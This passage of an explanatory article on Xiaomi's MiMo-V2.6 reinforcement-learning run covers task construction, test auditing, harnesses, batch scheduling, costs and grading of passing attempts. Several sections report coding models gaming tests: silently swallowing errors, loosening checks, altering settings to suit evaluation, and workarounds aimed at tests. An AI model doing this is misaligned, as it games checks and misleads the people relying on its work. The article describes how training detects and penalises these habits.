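| General work | 12% | about 188 | Analyse documents and write up the result | Checklist |
| Security | 4% | about 63 | Reproduce a known bug | Fixed rule |
| Context following | 3% | about 47 | – | – |

The percentages indicate roughly how much each domain influenced the model, because Xiaomi averaged the training signal within each task before averaging across tasks, which stopped long tasks from outweighing short ones. They don't measure the amount of text or computing time. The average attempt at a task from one source could be 90 times as long as the average from another, so a domain with few tasks may still have taken a lot of computing time.

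### Programming tasks

Xiaomi built repair tasks like the Astropy one from pull requests, which are changes that developers propose to projects on GitHub. Many pull requests link to an issue, where someone described the bug or the missing feature. If the description was complete enough, Xiaomi used it as the task. Otherwise a language model wrote the task description from the finished change and the surrounding code, with instructions to leave out details that would reveal the solution.

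Xiaomi employees contributed other programming requests from their daily work, including "vibe coding", in which a person describes the result they want and leaves the code to an AI. These requests came without tests, so agents wrote the tests. With a method called CodeMidas, agents chose a feature of an existing program and wrote a specification from its visible behaviour, which let the team use code that nobody had filed issues about. Some tasks gave the model many detailed requirements to meet at once. For the longest tasks, agents repeatedly added requirements and links between components until the work needed many changes that depended on one another. The 68 per cent also includes short puzzles from programming contests.

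A project's own tests can grade solutions wrongly. Developers write them with their own solution in mind, so a test may fail a correct solution that works differently. In the Astropy task, a test that required the developers' exact wording would fail a repair with an equally clear error message. Xiaomi revised or removed tests that required anything not in the task description. Tests can also be too lax and pass an incomplete repair.

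To look for both faults, the team had a coding agent try each task four times. An auditing agent then received the task, the reference solution, and the edits, test results and full logs from all four attempts. It worked out what a correct solution needed, judged each attempt against the task description, and compared its verdict with the test result. If an attempt passed the tests but the auditor judged it wrong, the tests were probably too lax. If an attempt failed but looked correct, the tests were probably too strict, or something had broken while they ran. Tasks with any disagreement were marked for further review.

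Four attempts won't expose every fault, and the auditor could misread an ambiguous task the same way the coding agent does. Xiaomi doesn't report how many tasks the audit flagged or how often the auditor was right.

The eight repeated test runs on each historical repair can also miss unreliable tests. They almost always catch a test that gives the wrong result half the time, but a test that goes wrong one time in ten gets through eight independent runs about 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸). Such tests would do the most damage on easy tasks, because training strongly discourages an attempt that is the only one to fail.

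### Office work, design and security

For general work, Xiaomi built thousands of small simulated workplaces, each with a folder of files and some software. Online services are slow, change without warning and can't easily be reset, so agents wrote local imitations that reproduce a real program's operations, output and error messages. One agent planned the contents of each workplace using web searches. Others created the files and filled the databases, and a reviewer checked that names, totals and dates were consistent throughout.

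新智元 mentions analyzing financial and legal documents as one kind of task. For example, the agent might have to compare a folder of supplier contracts with the payments in an accounts database and list the overpayments in a spreadsheet. The grader works through a checklist of yes-or-no items. Ordinary code can check whether the file has the right format and the total is correct, while a language model judges the parts written in prose.

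The team tested the checklists before training. An item was probably ambiguous if judge models disagreed on it, or if one model changed its answer when asked again. A reviewing agent studied attempts by weaker and stronger models, then loosened items that rejected valid work and tightened those that accepted incomplete work. The team also added checks for changes to unrelated files and tried the checklists on fake solutions that looked right.

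In design, copying an existing page is much easier to grade than creating an attractive new one. For copies, the grader mainly measures how closely the pixels match the original, and a language model adds an overall judgement. New work includes websites, games, slides and 3D scenes. For these, the grader checks that the result runs, follows the request, has a sound layout and meets a basic visual standard. It then compares the attempts side by side and rewards those that are clearly better.

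That suits GRPO, which already compares attempts within a group. But people disagree about good design far more than about whether a program passes its tests, so the model may be learning one grader's taste, which its users may not share.

The security tasks come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that finds bugs in open-source programs by feeding them unusual inputs. It has tens of thousands of confirmed bugs. The model receives a program and a description of one known bug, and has to produce an input that triggers that bug. Large programs can crash in many ways, so Xiaomi's grader accepts an attempt only if the type of error and its place in the code both match the original bug report.

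CyberGym, a public benchmark, instead requires the input to crash the old version of the program but not the repaired one. That test can reject a correct answer when the repair was incomplete, or give the wrong result because of unrelated changes between the versions. Xiaomi's rule gives the same result every time and takes almost no computation. It could still reject an input that triggers the right bug but crashes the program at a slightly different point.

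The tasks train the model to reproduce known bugs, not to find new ones, but Xiaomi describes the skill as a foundation for offensive security work. That makes the tasks more important than their 4 per cent share of the mixture suggests.

### Why so many harnesses?

A model trained in only one harness may learn habits that work only there. For example, it may rely on one text-editing tool and perform worse in a product that offers a different one. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, the starting point for Xiaomi's small open model, shows how large the effect can be. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs from real GitHub projects, it solved 58.4 per cent in one of Xiaomi's harnesses and 36.4 per cent in another.

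Xiaomi could have trained its models in finished products such as its own MiMo Code or OpenAI's Codex. But these products give the model many instructions that the grader doesn't check, so the model can learn to ignore them without lowering its score. Their parts also depend on one another, so researchers can't easily change one feature without affecting others.

The team therefore wrote "mini-harnesses", which all share one minimal loop and let the team replace the instructions, the tools and the handling of the record separately. All 16 attempts at a task use the same configuration, because otherwise an attempt could score higher just by having better tools. 新智元 counts 21 harnesses in the run. The October version of *MiMo-V2.6* gives no total, and the number would depend on whether two configurations of the same code count as one harness or two.

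In a separate experiment, the team trained the model on coding tasks in four mini-harnesses and tested it on DeepSWE in three harnesses absent from the training: Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source mini-swe-agent. The average pass rate in those three rose from about 50 to 66 per cent, so the skills clearly carried over. The result doesn't show that the variety of harnesses was responsible, though, because Xiaomi doesn't report training a model in a single harness and testing it in the same three.

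The small model became less dependent on its harness mostly through supervised fine-tuning. Before Xiaomi trained it, its SWE-bench Verified scores in its best and worst harnesses were 24 points apart. Fine-tuning on material from MiMo reduced the gap to 7 points. RL in four mini-harnesses then improved the score in every harness, by an average of 4.1 points in the training harnesses and 2.5 in the unfamiliar ones, but the gap stayed at 7.

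### The case for a single run, and against it

"You Only RL Once" is Xiaomi's slogan for training on all these domains together. According to 新智元's summary, Luo claims that one large mixed run can improve a model in every area at once, without a separate run for each kind of task.

In an analysis of *MiMo-V2.6* for the Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网, the journalist 郑佳美 suggests that training on different domains together might work because agents face many of the same decisions in each. Whether the job is to repair code or reconcile accounts, an agent has to notice what information is missing, choose a tool, check the result, and decide whether to keep searching or change the plan. Practice at these decisions in one domain could help in another.

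Mixing tasks also has drawbacks. An update that helps with one kind of task can make the model worse at another, which researchers call the see-saw effect. A fault in one domain can also stop training in all of them. Flash's run had to restart after the computers handling the security tasks crashed, although those tasks made up only 4 per cent of the mixture.

Xiaomi trained its earlier models with a method that avoids much of this, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* introduced it in January 2026, and Xiaomi used it again for V2.5-Pro. The team first uses RL to train a specialist for each domain, and then a single student model learns from all the specialists. As the student works on a task, the specialist for that domain supplies a signal for every token. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes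 MOPD, which combines the behaviour of different models, from mixed RL, which combines the rewards from different tasks.

*MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models from other developers trained with the technique. When Xiaomi built V2.6 around a single mixed run, it moved away from a method that several competitors were using and that its own researchers had just defended in print.

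### The June comparison

That defence came on 29 June 2026, less than three months before the V2.6 runs. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of combining skills in one model. Luo is also a corresponding author of this paper.

The researchers started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 30 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. From this common starting point, they trained three specialists by RL. They also trained one model on all three domains at once, with each batch made up of 35 per cent mathematics, 35 per cent instruction following and 30 per cent software engineering. They trained another model on the domains one after the other, and used MOPD to train a student model from the three specialists.

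To put the domains on a common scale, the researchers calculated how much of each specialist's improvement a method recovered:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{s - s_{\text{start}}}{s_{\text{specialist}} - s_{\text{start}}} .$$

Here *s* is the accuracy of the model under test. A score of 0 means no improvement over the starting point, and 1 means the model matches the specialist. For example, mixed RL raised accuracy in software engineering from 35.8 to 48.8 per cent and the specialist reached 51.2, so mixed RL scored 13.0/15.4, or 0.84. The last column of the table averages the three domains.

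| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50.0 | 63.4 | 35.8 | 0 |
| Separate specialists | 59.2 | 87.0 | 51.2 | 1 |
| One domain after another | 55.2 | 86.5 | 47.8 | 0.775 |
| All domains mixed | 58.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 0.882 |
| Specialists, then MOPD | 58.4 | 85.9 | 50.4 | 0.937 |

The accuracies are percentages, and those for mathematics and instruction following are each averaged over two tests. Ma and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the student on text generated by the specialists, which scored 0.824, and combining the specialists' parameters, which scored 0.857 at best.

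MOPD came first, but its lead over mixed RL was small. In software engineering it led by 1.6 percentage points, or eight of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and the researchers ran each problem only once. In mathematics it led by about 0.2 points. Mixed RL scored higher on one of the two mathematics tests and one of the two instruction tests. A second set of training runs might well have narrowed or reversed the gap.

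The evidence against training on one domain after another is stronger. The model trained this way learned instruction following first, then mathematics, then software engineering, and it got worse at mathematics during the last stage. It recovered only 57 per cent of the specialist's gain in mathematics, while mixed RL recovered 89 per cent. If a developer wants to use RL alone, this result favours mixing the domains.

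Ma and colleagues also found that the last stage of MOPD needed far fewer attempts than mixed RL. The student approached its final level after about 25,000 attempts in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, whereas mixed RL needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain. But each specialist had already used 150,000 to 175,000 attempts, so MOPD didn't save attempts overall.

Their practical arguments for training separate specialists hold even if accuracy differs by a few points. Each team can choose its own training settings and work at the same time as the others, and if one run fails, only that specialist has to start again.

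The V2.6 report doesn't explain why Xiaomi changed its approach, and it doesn't compare a mixed run with separate specialists at any model size. For the small open model, the team trained a separate version for each domain but reports no version trained on all of them.

The June result might not apply to V2.6, for two plausible reasons. Most of V2.6's domains involve working through tools, so they have more in common with each other than mathematics and instruction following have with software engineering. V2.6 also used batches about twelve times as large as the 2,048 attempts in June's mixed run, and larger batches should make the combined update less erratic. Xiaomi has published no test of either explanation.

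Xiaomi still used an extended version of MOPD for the final round of training, and some of the teachers in that round had themselves been trained with mixed RL. The slogan therefore describes the main run better than the training as a whole.

### Keeping the mixture steady

Training on everything together also makes it hard to fill a batch. If the system took whichever attempts finished first, quick tasks would crowd out slow ones. It also has to replace the all-pass and all-fail groups it discards, and the discard rate differs from source to source. Across 25 data sources, the team found that the average duration of an attempt varied 66-fold and the average amount of generated text 90-fold. (新智元 gave 56-fold and 159-fold in September. The averages moved as training went on, so the figures may come from different points in the runs.)

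A scheduler called the Sample Mixer decides how many attempts from each source to have under way. Suppose source *i* must supply $B_i$ usable groups per step, and a fraction $r_i$ of its groups survive the filter. The system then has to generate $B_i / r_i$ groups. If an attempt takes time $t_i$, the number in progress at any moment has to be proportional to

$$t_i \times \frac{B_i}{r_i} .$$

For example, a quick source might have to supply 100 groups, with attempts that take 10 minutes each. If the filter removes half of its groups, the system must start 200, which makes 2,000 group-minutes of work. A slow source might have to supply only 20 groups, with attempts that take five hours each. If the filter removes three quarters of its groups, the system must start 80, which makes 24,000 group-minutes. The slow source therefore needs twelve times as many attempts in progress, although it supplies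 a fifth as many groups.

The scheduler also has to choose which source gets the next free place. It gives each source a weight:

$$w_i = \alpha \frac{B_i}{r_i} + (1 - \alpha) \frac{\max(B_i - A_i,\, 0)}{r_i} ,$$

where $A_i$ is the number of groups already accepted for the current batch. The first term keeps every source running at its usual rate, and the second favours sources that are behind. Xiaomi sets α to 0.5, which gives both terms equal importance.

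Suppose the quick source has delivered all 100 of its groups and the slow one only 5 of its 20. With α at 0, every new place goes to the slow source, so the quick one has little under way when the next batch begins. With α at 1, the quick source still gets 200 places for every 80 that go to the slow one, however far behind the slow one is. At 0.5, the ratio is 100 to 70. In a simulation with six sources, 0.5 kept the mix of running attempts steadier than 0 did and filled the batch more evenly than 1 did. Xiaomi doesn't report how much the choice of α affected the trained models.

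After the scheduler chooses a source, another part of the system uses earlier attempts from that source to estimate how much memory the new attempt will need. It then sends the attempt to a group of chips with enough free memory.

The first batch of a run is harder to collect because no slow attempts are under way yet. In the team's measurements, it took about 1.8 times as long as later batches. The first attempts to finish also tend to be the shortest from each slow source, so even a batch with the right number of tasks from every source can be unrepresentative. Xiaomi fills some of the gaps with stored attempts from the slow sources, but only in the first batch after a start or restart.

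## What happened in the 30 training steps, and what did they cost?

A batch is full when every data source has delivered its share of groups, and the training software can then update the model. Each full batch holds 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or 25,088 trajectories, so 30 batches contain 752,640. 新智元 reports a total of about 750,000 but doesn't make clear whether that covers one model or both. It matches the calculated total for one model, so Pro and Flash together learned from about 1.5 million trajectories.

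A batch contains 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, or 108,000 to 147,000 per trajectory, which *MiMo-V2.6* rounds to 110,000 to 150,000. Each trajectory is about as long as a novel. These totals exclude groups that were filtered out because every attempt passed or every attempt failed. Xiaomi doesn't report how many attempts it discarded over the whole run.

In the Astropy repair, when one of the 16 attempts finishes, the software runs the tests, records the reward and cleans up the container. It stores the full trajectory and passes the scheduler only a short record with the reward, the length and the trajectory's location. An agent that takes many screenshots can produce gigabytes in a single attempt. After all 16 attempts have finished, a grading agent may compare them and revise the rewards while other tasks continue. The software then filters the group and calculates the advantages.

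Once the batch is complete, the software divides it among the chips, works out how each token's probability should change, and adjusts the parameters. Before the next step begins, it rounds the experts' new weights to four bits and loads them into the program that generates attempts.

### Why the software doesn't wait for slow attempts

In the simplest form of RL, all the chips generate attempts, then all grade them, then all update the model. Grading doesn't start until the last attempt has finished. That works well when every attempt is a short answer to a mathematics problem, but some agent tasks take five minutes and others several hours. If attempts average one hour and the slowest takes five, four fifths of the generating capacity is idle on average.

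Xiaomi needs the Sample Mixer because quick tasks would crowd out slow ones if it avoided the wait by training on whatever finished first. MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, adds in *Forge Scalable Agent RL Framework and Algorithm*, an account of its own RL system, that the hard tasks then arrive later in clusters and that the shifting mixture makes learning unstable.

When the batch fills up, the software pauses any attempt still running, updates the model, and resumes the attempt from the same point with the new parameters. 新智元 describes generation, grading and training as one continuous pipeline, but *MiMo-V2.6* mentions pauses between training steps. Generation apparently stops during each update, so "fully asynchronous" means only that no update waits for a slow attempt.

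When an attempt resumes after an update, the software has to recompute the keys and values in the KV cache because they came from the old parameters. If an agent has reached 100,000 tokens, the software must process all 100,000 again before the agent can write another. Xiaomi chose a large batch partly because it requires fewer updates, and so causes fewer interruptions, for the same number of attempts.

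Agents also spend a lot of time waiting for tools. While a project's tests run, the model has nothing to compute, but its cache still takes up scarce memory on the chip. To make room for other attempts, the software moves the cache to the server's ordinary memory and brings it back when the tool returns its result.

### Learning from an older model's attempts

Pausing and resuming means that an older version of the model produced some of the material in each batch. Xiaomi sets the "staleness" at 4, which appears to mean that an attempt may lag at most four updates behind the current model. The whole run has only 30 updates, and four of them take about 13 hours at the pace of Pro's early steps.

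GRPO assumes that the model learns from its own current behaviour, so the training objective needs a correction:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{16} A_i \sum_{t} M_{i,t}\, r_{i,t}\, \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t})\right] .$$

Here $o_{i,t}$ is the *t*-th token of the *i*-th attempt at a task, and *N* is the total number of tokens in the 16 attempts. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the current model assigns to the token, given everything before it, and $A_i$ is the advantage. Minimizing $\mathcal{L}$ reinforces or discourages each token according to its advantage, as in plain GRPO. The other two factors, $r$ and $M$, deal with old data.

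The first is a ratio:

$$r_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t})} ,$$

where $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the generating model gave the token when it wrote it. Suppose the old model chose a certain search command with probability 0.10, and the current model would choose it with probability 0.20. The batch then contains only half as many examples of the command as the current model would produce, so the software counts each one twice. An attempt that ran through several updates contains tokens from several versions of the model, and each token keeps the probability recorded when it was written.

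The second factor, $M$, is 1 if the ratio lies within set limits and 0 if it doesn't. The limits start at 0.2 and 5. If the current model gives that search command a probability of 0.01, the ratio is 0.1, so the token is left out of the update. Positive and negative advantages have separate limits, which the team adjusted according to the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how varied its choices are. When entropy fell too low, the team widened the limits for positive advantages and narrowed those for negative ones. This probably helps because the extra positive examples include choices that have become rare, and reinforcing those choices keeps them available.

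The correction is only approximate because it doesn't account for whether the current model would have reached the same point in the attempt. A complete correction would also multiply in the ratios of all the preceding tokens, which is unworkable for trajectories this long. If each ratio were only 1.001, the product over 100,000 tokens would exceed 10⁴³. Correcting each token separately avoids such numbers, but it works well only while the old and new models behave similarly, and the limit on staleness keeps them close.

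The ratio should also be exactly 1 when the model hasn't changed. This is hard to achieve because Xiaomi generates text with one program (SGLang) and trains with another (Megatron-LM), and small numerical differences between them can send a token to different experts. SGLang therefore records which experts it used, and Megatron-LM uses the same ones and applies the same four-bit rounding to their weights.

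Sampling causes another mismatch. During generation, the model chooses only among the most likely tokens, typically those that make up 97 per cent of the probability. This shortlist averages fewer than five tokens. Leaving out the rest makes every token on the list slightly more probable. If the training program calculated probabilities over the full vocabulary, the ratio would be wrong even for a fresh attempt. So it receives the shortlist used for each generated token and calculates probabilities over only those candidates.

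### Keeping the work spread across the experts

The clearest threat to Pro's training came from the router, which assigns tokens to experts. The team ran Pro's RL both with a router that could learn and with a frozen one. When the router could learn, it sent more and more of the work to a few experts. The table gives the figures for one layer:

| Measure | Learning router, start | Learning router, step 20 | Frozen router |
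|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of load between experts (standard deviation divided by mean) | 0.78 | 2.0 | about 0.7 |
| Busiest expert's load, relative to the mean | 6× | 16× | about 5.5× |
| Experts with less than a tenth of the mean load | 0.5% | 22% | about 1% |

By step 20, about 84 of the layer's 384 experts were nearly idle, up from two. The experts sit on different chips, so the chip with the busiest expert delays the others and may run out of memory.

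To find the cause, the team took the model from step 20 and restored only the router's parameters to their values from before RL. The load became almost as even as at the start, and benchmark scores did not change. The experts themselves were therefore sound, and the router's drift had brought no measurable benefit. Xiaomi froze the router for the main runs.

This is a strong test of the cause, although the published figures cover only one layer. The unchanged scores also suggest that the imbalance hurt speed and memory use more than ability, at least over 20 steps. It is unclear whether a frozen router would hold a model back in a much longer run, since new skills might eventually require dividing the work differently.

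Xiaomi added a separate safeguard for malformed tool calls. An attempt can pass despite a call to a tool that doesn't exist, and plain GRPO would reinforce that call along with the rest of the attempt. Xiaomi gives the faulty tokens no reinforcement if the attempt passes and extra discouragement if it fails. It then rescales the weights of the other tokens to keep the total reinforcement and total discouragement about the same. Too much discouragement can make a model's output increasingly random, because it makes some outputs less likely without favouring any particular alternative.

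### Failures and restarts

The failures that Xiaomi describes were all in the machinery. None was a collapse in what the models had learned.

Most of the hardware interruptions came from GPU memory errors that the chips could detect but not correct. Pro also had to restart after step 14, when the software lost its network connection to the grader. Luo had shared the dashboard at step 12, so the public could see this restart. Flash restarted between steps 15 and 16, after the security-task computers failed and just before its run became public.

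Some failures came from the asynchronous design. The software estimated how much memory new attempts would need from finished ones, and just after a start only short attempts had finished. Because the estimates were too low, it admitted too many attempts, which used up both the chips' memory and the reserve on the servers. The team refined the method, but after a restart, one harness produced attempts less than half as long as the others did on the same coding tasks, which made the estimates inaccurate again.

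Freezing the router kept the load even across a full batch, but not always within the small portions that the chips process at a time. In one portion, a single chip received more than 30 times the average number of tokens and ran out of memory. Late in Flash's run, longer attempts also overloaded the servers' main memory while the software was packing a batch.

The software can leave attempts that fail for such reasons out of the update. Otherwise, training would treat a crash as a failed repair and discourage whatever the model had written before the crash.

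### The bill

The RL run cost about $2.62 million for Pro and $850,000 for Flash, Franzen reports, and both finished in under six days. *MiMo-V2.6* rounds the costs to $2.6 million and $0.9 million. Divided by 752,640 trajectories, Franzen's figures come to $3.48 per trajectory for Pro and $1.13 for Flash, or about $56 and $18 per task at 16 attempts each. Flash cost 32 per cent as much as Pro, close to the ratio of their active parameters, which is 36 per cent.

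Pro's money went to three things:

| Work | Share | Total | Per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating attempts | 43.8% | $1.15 million | $1.52 |
| Updating the model | 43.5% | $1.14 million | $1.51 |
| Grading | 12.7% | $0.33 million | $0.44 |

The $1.52 for generation looks high compared with Xiaomi's own prices. A customer whose agent ran for 100 turns and built up a record of 130,000 tokens would pay about 14 cents, even if every new token were charged at the output price. Part of the difference must come from discarded groups and rebuilding caches after each update. Xiaomi may also be selling below cost, or the dashboard's figure may be based on a high price for the chips.

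Xiaomi doesn't explain how it calculated the dollar figures, but press readings of the dashboard suggest that it multiplied the running time by a fixed hourly price for a fixed set of chips. 中国宁波网's *每小时成本超3万美元！沉寂半年后小米罗福莉直播大模型训练过程* (2026) recorded $890,000 for Pro after 43 hours and $397,000 for Flash after 38. Two hours later in each run, the totals were over $930,000 and $420,000, according to 每日经济新闻's *“AI才女”罗福莉直播展示“钞能力”*. Both readings work out at about $20,700 an hour for Pro and $10,500 for Flash.

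*MiMo-V2.6* mentions "thousands of GPUs" but doesn't give the exact number, the chip model or the hourly rate. 新智元 puts the number at 4,000. If that is the total for both runs, the rate is about $7.80 per GPU-hour, and if Pro alone used 4,000, it is about $5.20. Either figure could be a rental price, an internal charge or an estimate that includes other equipment. GPU-hours would be a better starting point for budgeting a similar run, but Xiaomi hasn't published them.

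The figures also cover only the two final runs. They leave out pre-training, mid-training, supervised fine-tuning, the last round of learning from teacher models, the agents that built and audited the tasks, and nearly half a year of experiments. Those experiments included a discarded 20-step run in which the router kept learning. *MiMo-V2.6* describes it as otherwise identical to the run with the frozen router, so it presumably used the full batch. It would then have cost about $1.3 million, about half as much as Pro's final run.

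The cost figure also leaves out salaries. 虎嗅网's *一边烧钱，一边降价，大模型靠什么赚钱？* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI for four earlier models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of development costs, hardware for 47 to 67 per cent and energy for 2 to 6 per cent. Those shares cover whole development projects, so they can't be applied to one RL run, but employing several dozen people for half a year is clearly a large expense compared with $3.5 million of computing.

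### Do the dashboard readings fit the final totals?

爱范儿 recorded the dashboard while both runs were in progress, which makes it possible to compare the early steps with the rest:

| | Pro | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Steps completed | 12 | 17 |
| Cost so far | $806,349 | $354,499 |
| Cost per step so far | about $67,000 | about $21,000 |
| Cost per later step, from the final total | about $101,000 | about $38,000 |
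| Tokens so far | 25.1 billion | 40.5 billion |
| Tokens per step so far | 2.1 billion | 2.4 billion |

At the early pace, Pro would have cost about $2.0 million and Flash $0.63 million. The final costs were 30 and 36 per cent higher, respectively. Restarts probably account for some of the increase, if the dashboard kept counting while the team repaired the system. Longer attempts also account for some of it. The models used more tokens on Xiaomi's benchmarks as training went on, and longer attempts overloaded the servers late in Flash's run.

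Longer attempts would also help explain why the dashboard showed fewer tokens per step than the 2.7 to 3.7 billion reported in *MiMo-V2.6*. Pro averaged about 83,000 tokens per trajectory over its first 12 steps, but by the time of the reading the average context was already close to 100,000. If token use rose in proportion to cost, Pro averaged about 2.7 billion tokens per step over the whole run and Flash about 3.2 billion, both within the reported range.

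But that estimate is generous, because restarts add cost without adding tokens and long attempts cost more per token. If Pro's true average was lower, growth alone can't explain the gap, and the dashboard must have left out some tokens that the technical report counts. Either way, the published range doesn't fit the dashboard's figures for Pro's first 12 steps.

The timing fits better. At $20,700 an hour, spending $2.62 million takes 127 hours, or 5.3 days, which agrees with "under six". Pro's run would then have ended during the night of 20 to 21 September in Beijing, at most about a day before the release. That would have left very little time for the last round of learning from teacher models, which is further evidence that the "-RL" weights predate that round.

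### Was it the largest open run?

Luo claims that V2.6 was very probably the largest single RL run in the open-source world. Whether that is true depends on what one counts, as two well-documented runs from 2025 show.

DeepSeek published figures for R1-Zero, its first R1 reasoning model, which it trained by RL without supervised fine-tuning. The run used about 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $2 each, or $202,000 in total. It made 10,400 updates with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers. That is seven times as many attempts as Pro made and nearly 350 times as many updates. But R1-Zero did not use tools, and for most of the run its answers were limited to 32,768 tokens, less than a third of Pro's average.

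MiniMax reported that the RL of its open model M1 took three weeks on 512 chips and cost $534,700 at rental prices. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours. If 4,000 chips worked on Pro for 127 hours, its run took about 508,000 GPU-hours, or twice as many. If Pro and Flash shared the 4,000 chips in proportion to cost, Pro used about 340,000. In either case Pro used more GPU-hours than M1, but the difference is much smaller than the fivefold difference in dollars because the two companies priced a GPU-hour so differently. The chips may not be comparable either.

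Luo's claim is plausible if the runs are compared by computing power, and Pro's run was larger than both of these by that measure, but the claim is wrong if they are compared by the number of attempts or updates. The comparison is weakest for 2026, when RL budgets had grown and few developers of large open models published theirs. According to 新智元, Luo also wrote that the research and engineering behind V2.6 were harder than for DeepSeek R1. She had worked at DeepSeek, so she can compare the two companies' work better than most people can, but no published figure could settle whether she is right.

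## How did Xiaomi rank attempts that all passed?

Plain GRPO gives all five passing Astropy repairs the same advantage, but the project's maintainers would probably accept one that changes two lines and send back one that rewrites the whole table class.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that maintainers would reject roughly half of AI-generated contributions that pass automated tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-generated contributions for the study, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not respond to feedback, so the figure may be too high for newer models.

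Reviewers have to remove some code that the task never needed. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) counted 2,717 unneeded edits in 6,724 successful patches (a patch is the set of changes an agent submits), or about two for every five patches. Tests are not a good way to find these edits. The study simulated a clean-up that used the agents' own tests to decide which edits to undo. It removed 70 per cent of the unneeded edits, but more than two fifths of the edits it undid were needed.

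Long training on tests alone can strengthen such habits. *MiMo-V2.6* describes audits of models trained without quality grading. These models increasingly added branches for situations that might never arise, exposed internal functions to other programs, caught errors and carried on silently, loosened input checks, and changed settings to suit the evaluation. Each trick slightly raises the chance of passing, and a pass-or-fail reward doesn't penalize it. The report gives no counts from these audits and doesn't say whether people or a model did them.

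Xiaomi used two methods to tell passing attempts apart, each on a separate set of tasks. It applied Groupwise Reward Synthesis (GRS) to some of the tasks that the model usually solved, and Groupwise Advantage Redistribution (GAR) to the rest of the model's coding-agent tasks. Xiaomi doesn't report how many tasks it used each method on.

### GRS: a scoring guide written in advance

GRS begins before the training run. The team collects several attempts at a task and gives them to an agent, along with the task description and the project's code. The agent looks for differences in approach, recurring mistakes, and good habits that may appear in only one attempt. It then writes a two-part scoring guide for that task.

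One part of the guide covers whether the finished code meets the requirements, handles unusual cases, and fits the surrounding code. The other covers how the model worked, such as whether it gathered evidence before editing and checked the effects of a change. For the Astropy repair, the criteria might include whether the new message names the missing column and whether the model reproduced the misleading message before changing anything.

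The agent can include in the guide a requirement that every attempt missed, if the task supports it, but it shouldn't turn one successful attempt's choices into rules for all the others.

During training, a grading agent enters the container of each new attempt, inspects the code, the test results and the record, and gives two scores. The reward is their product with the test result:

$$R_i = R_i^{\text{test}} \times S_i^{\text{solution}} \times S_i^{\text{behaviour}} .$$

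If the scores run from 0 to 1, a passing attempt that scores 0.9 for its code and 0.8 for its way of working gets 0.72 overall. An attempt that fails the tests gets 0, no matter how good its code is.

This lets training use groups that contribute nothing under plain GRPO. Suppose all 16 attempts pass, and the product is 0.9 for eight of them and 0.6 for the other eight. The mean is 0.75, so the better half gets an advantage of +0.15 and the other half gets −0.15. With test results alone, every advantage would be zero. That is probably why Xiaomi chose GRS for tasks with high pass rates, where such groups are common. Training can also discourage an attempt that passed, because its advantage can be negative.

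According to the technical report, the agent writes the guides before training and the team reuses them throughout. If the model picks up a new bad habit at step 20, GRS penalises it only where a guide already covers it. 郑佳美's analysis of *MiMo-V2.6* suggests instead that the criteria change as the model shows new weaknesses during training. Xiaomi has published no comparison of training with and without GRS, so all the experimental evidence concerns GAR.

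### GAR: an agent that compares all 16 attempts

In GAR, once all 16 attempts have finished, a grading agent receives them together in one workspace, with the task, the code, the submitted patches and the test output. It has no guide prepared for each task. Dong and colleagues use the name GAGAR for the combination of this agent and the redistribution of credit.

Sixteen attempts come to about 2 million tokens, twice what fits in Pro's context window. The agent therefore starts from a turn-by-turn summary and decides what to read more closely. It checks the patches against the project's code and the test logs, and can run more tests if reading doesn't settle a question. Any criticism has to cite a place in the patch, an event in the record, or an execution result. The agent uses failed attempts to understand the task, but ranks only the passing ones.

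Having the historical fix at hand doesn't make resemblance to it a criterion. The agent may use the fix to understand the task, and then scores each passing attempt from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable approach | 30% | Fixing the root cause | Working around the symptom |
| Precise implementation | 25% | Changes in the right places that cover all the required behaviour | Scattered special cases, redundant fallbacks |
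| Minimal changes | 20% | Only the edits the task needs | Unrelated restructuring, redundant helper functions |
| No side effects | 15% | Leaving other behaviour and public interfaces alone | New risks in central parts of the code |
| Consistency with the project | 10% | Using the project's existing mechanisms and conventions | Improvised mechanisms, odd style or comments |

Fixed rules then sort the attempts into three tiers and give each one a discount factor. The values below are the ones Dong and colleagues used for Flash:

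| Tier | Which attempts | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Top | At least 4 on every criterion, with no serious fault in the way of working and nothing newly broken | 1 for the best, 0.9 for the others |
| Middle | All the rest | From 0.85 for the best down to 0.4 for the worst |
| Bottom | An unrequested rewrite, a workaround aimed at the tests, a score of 1 for approach, or at most 2 for both minimal changes and side effects | 0.2 |

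The weighted scores set the initial order within a tier. The agent can change that order if it gives evidence, and can declare a tie.

Using ranks makes the method less dependent on the exact scores, but it is crude in small groups. If only two attempts fall in the middle tier and the agent doesn't call a tie, one gets 0.85 and the other 0.4, however slight the difference between them.

### Moving credit without changing the total

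The factors alone would only take credit away. GAR gives it back to the passing attempts in proportion to their discounted advantages. If $P$ is the set of passing attempts and $f_i$ the factor of attempt *i*, the new advantage of a passing attempt is

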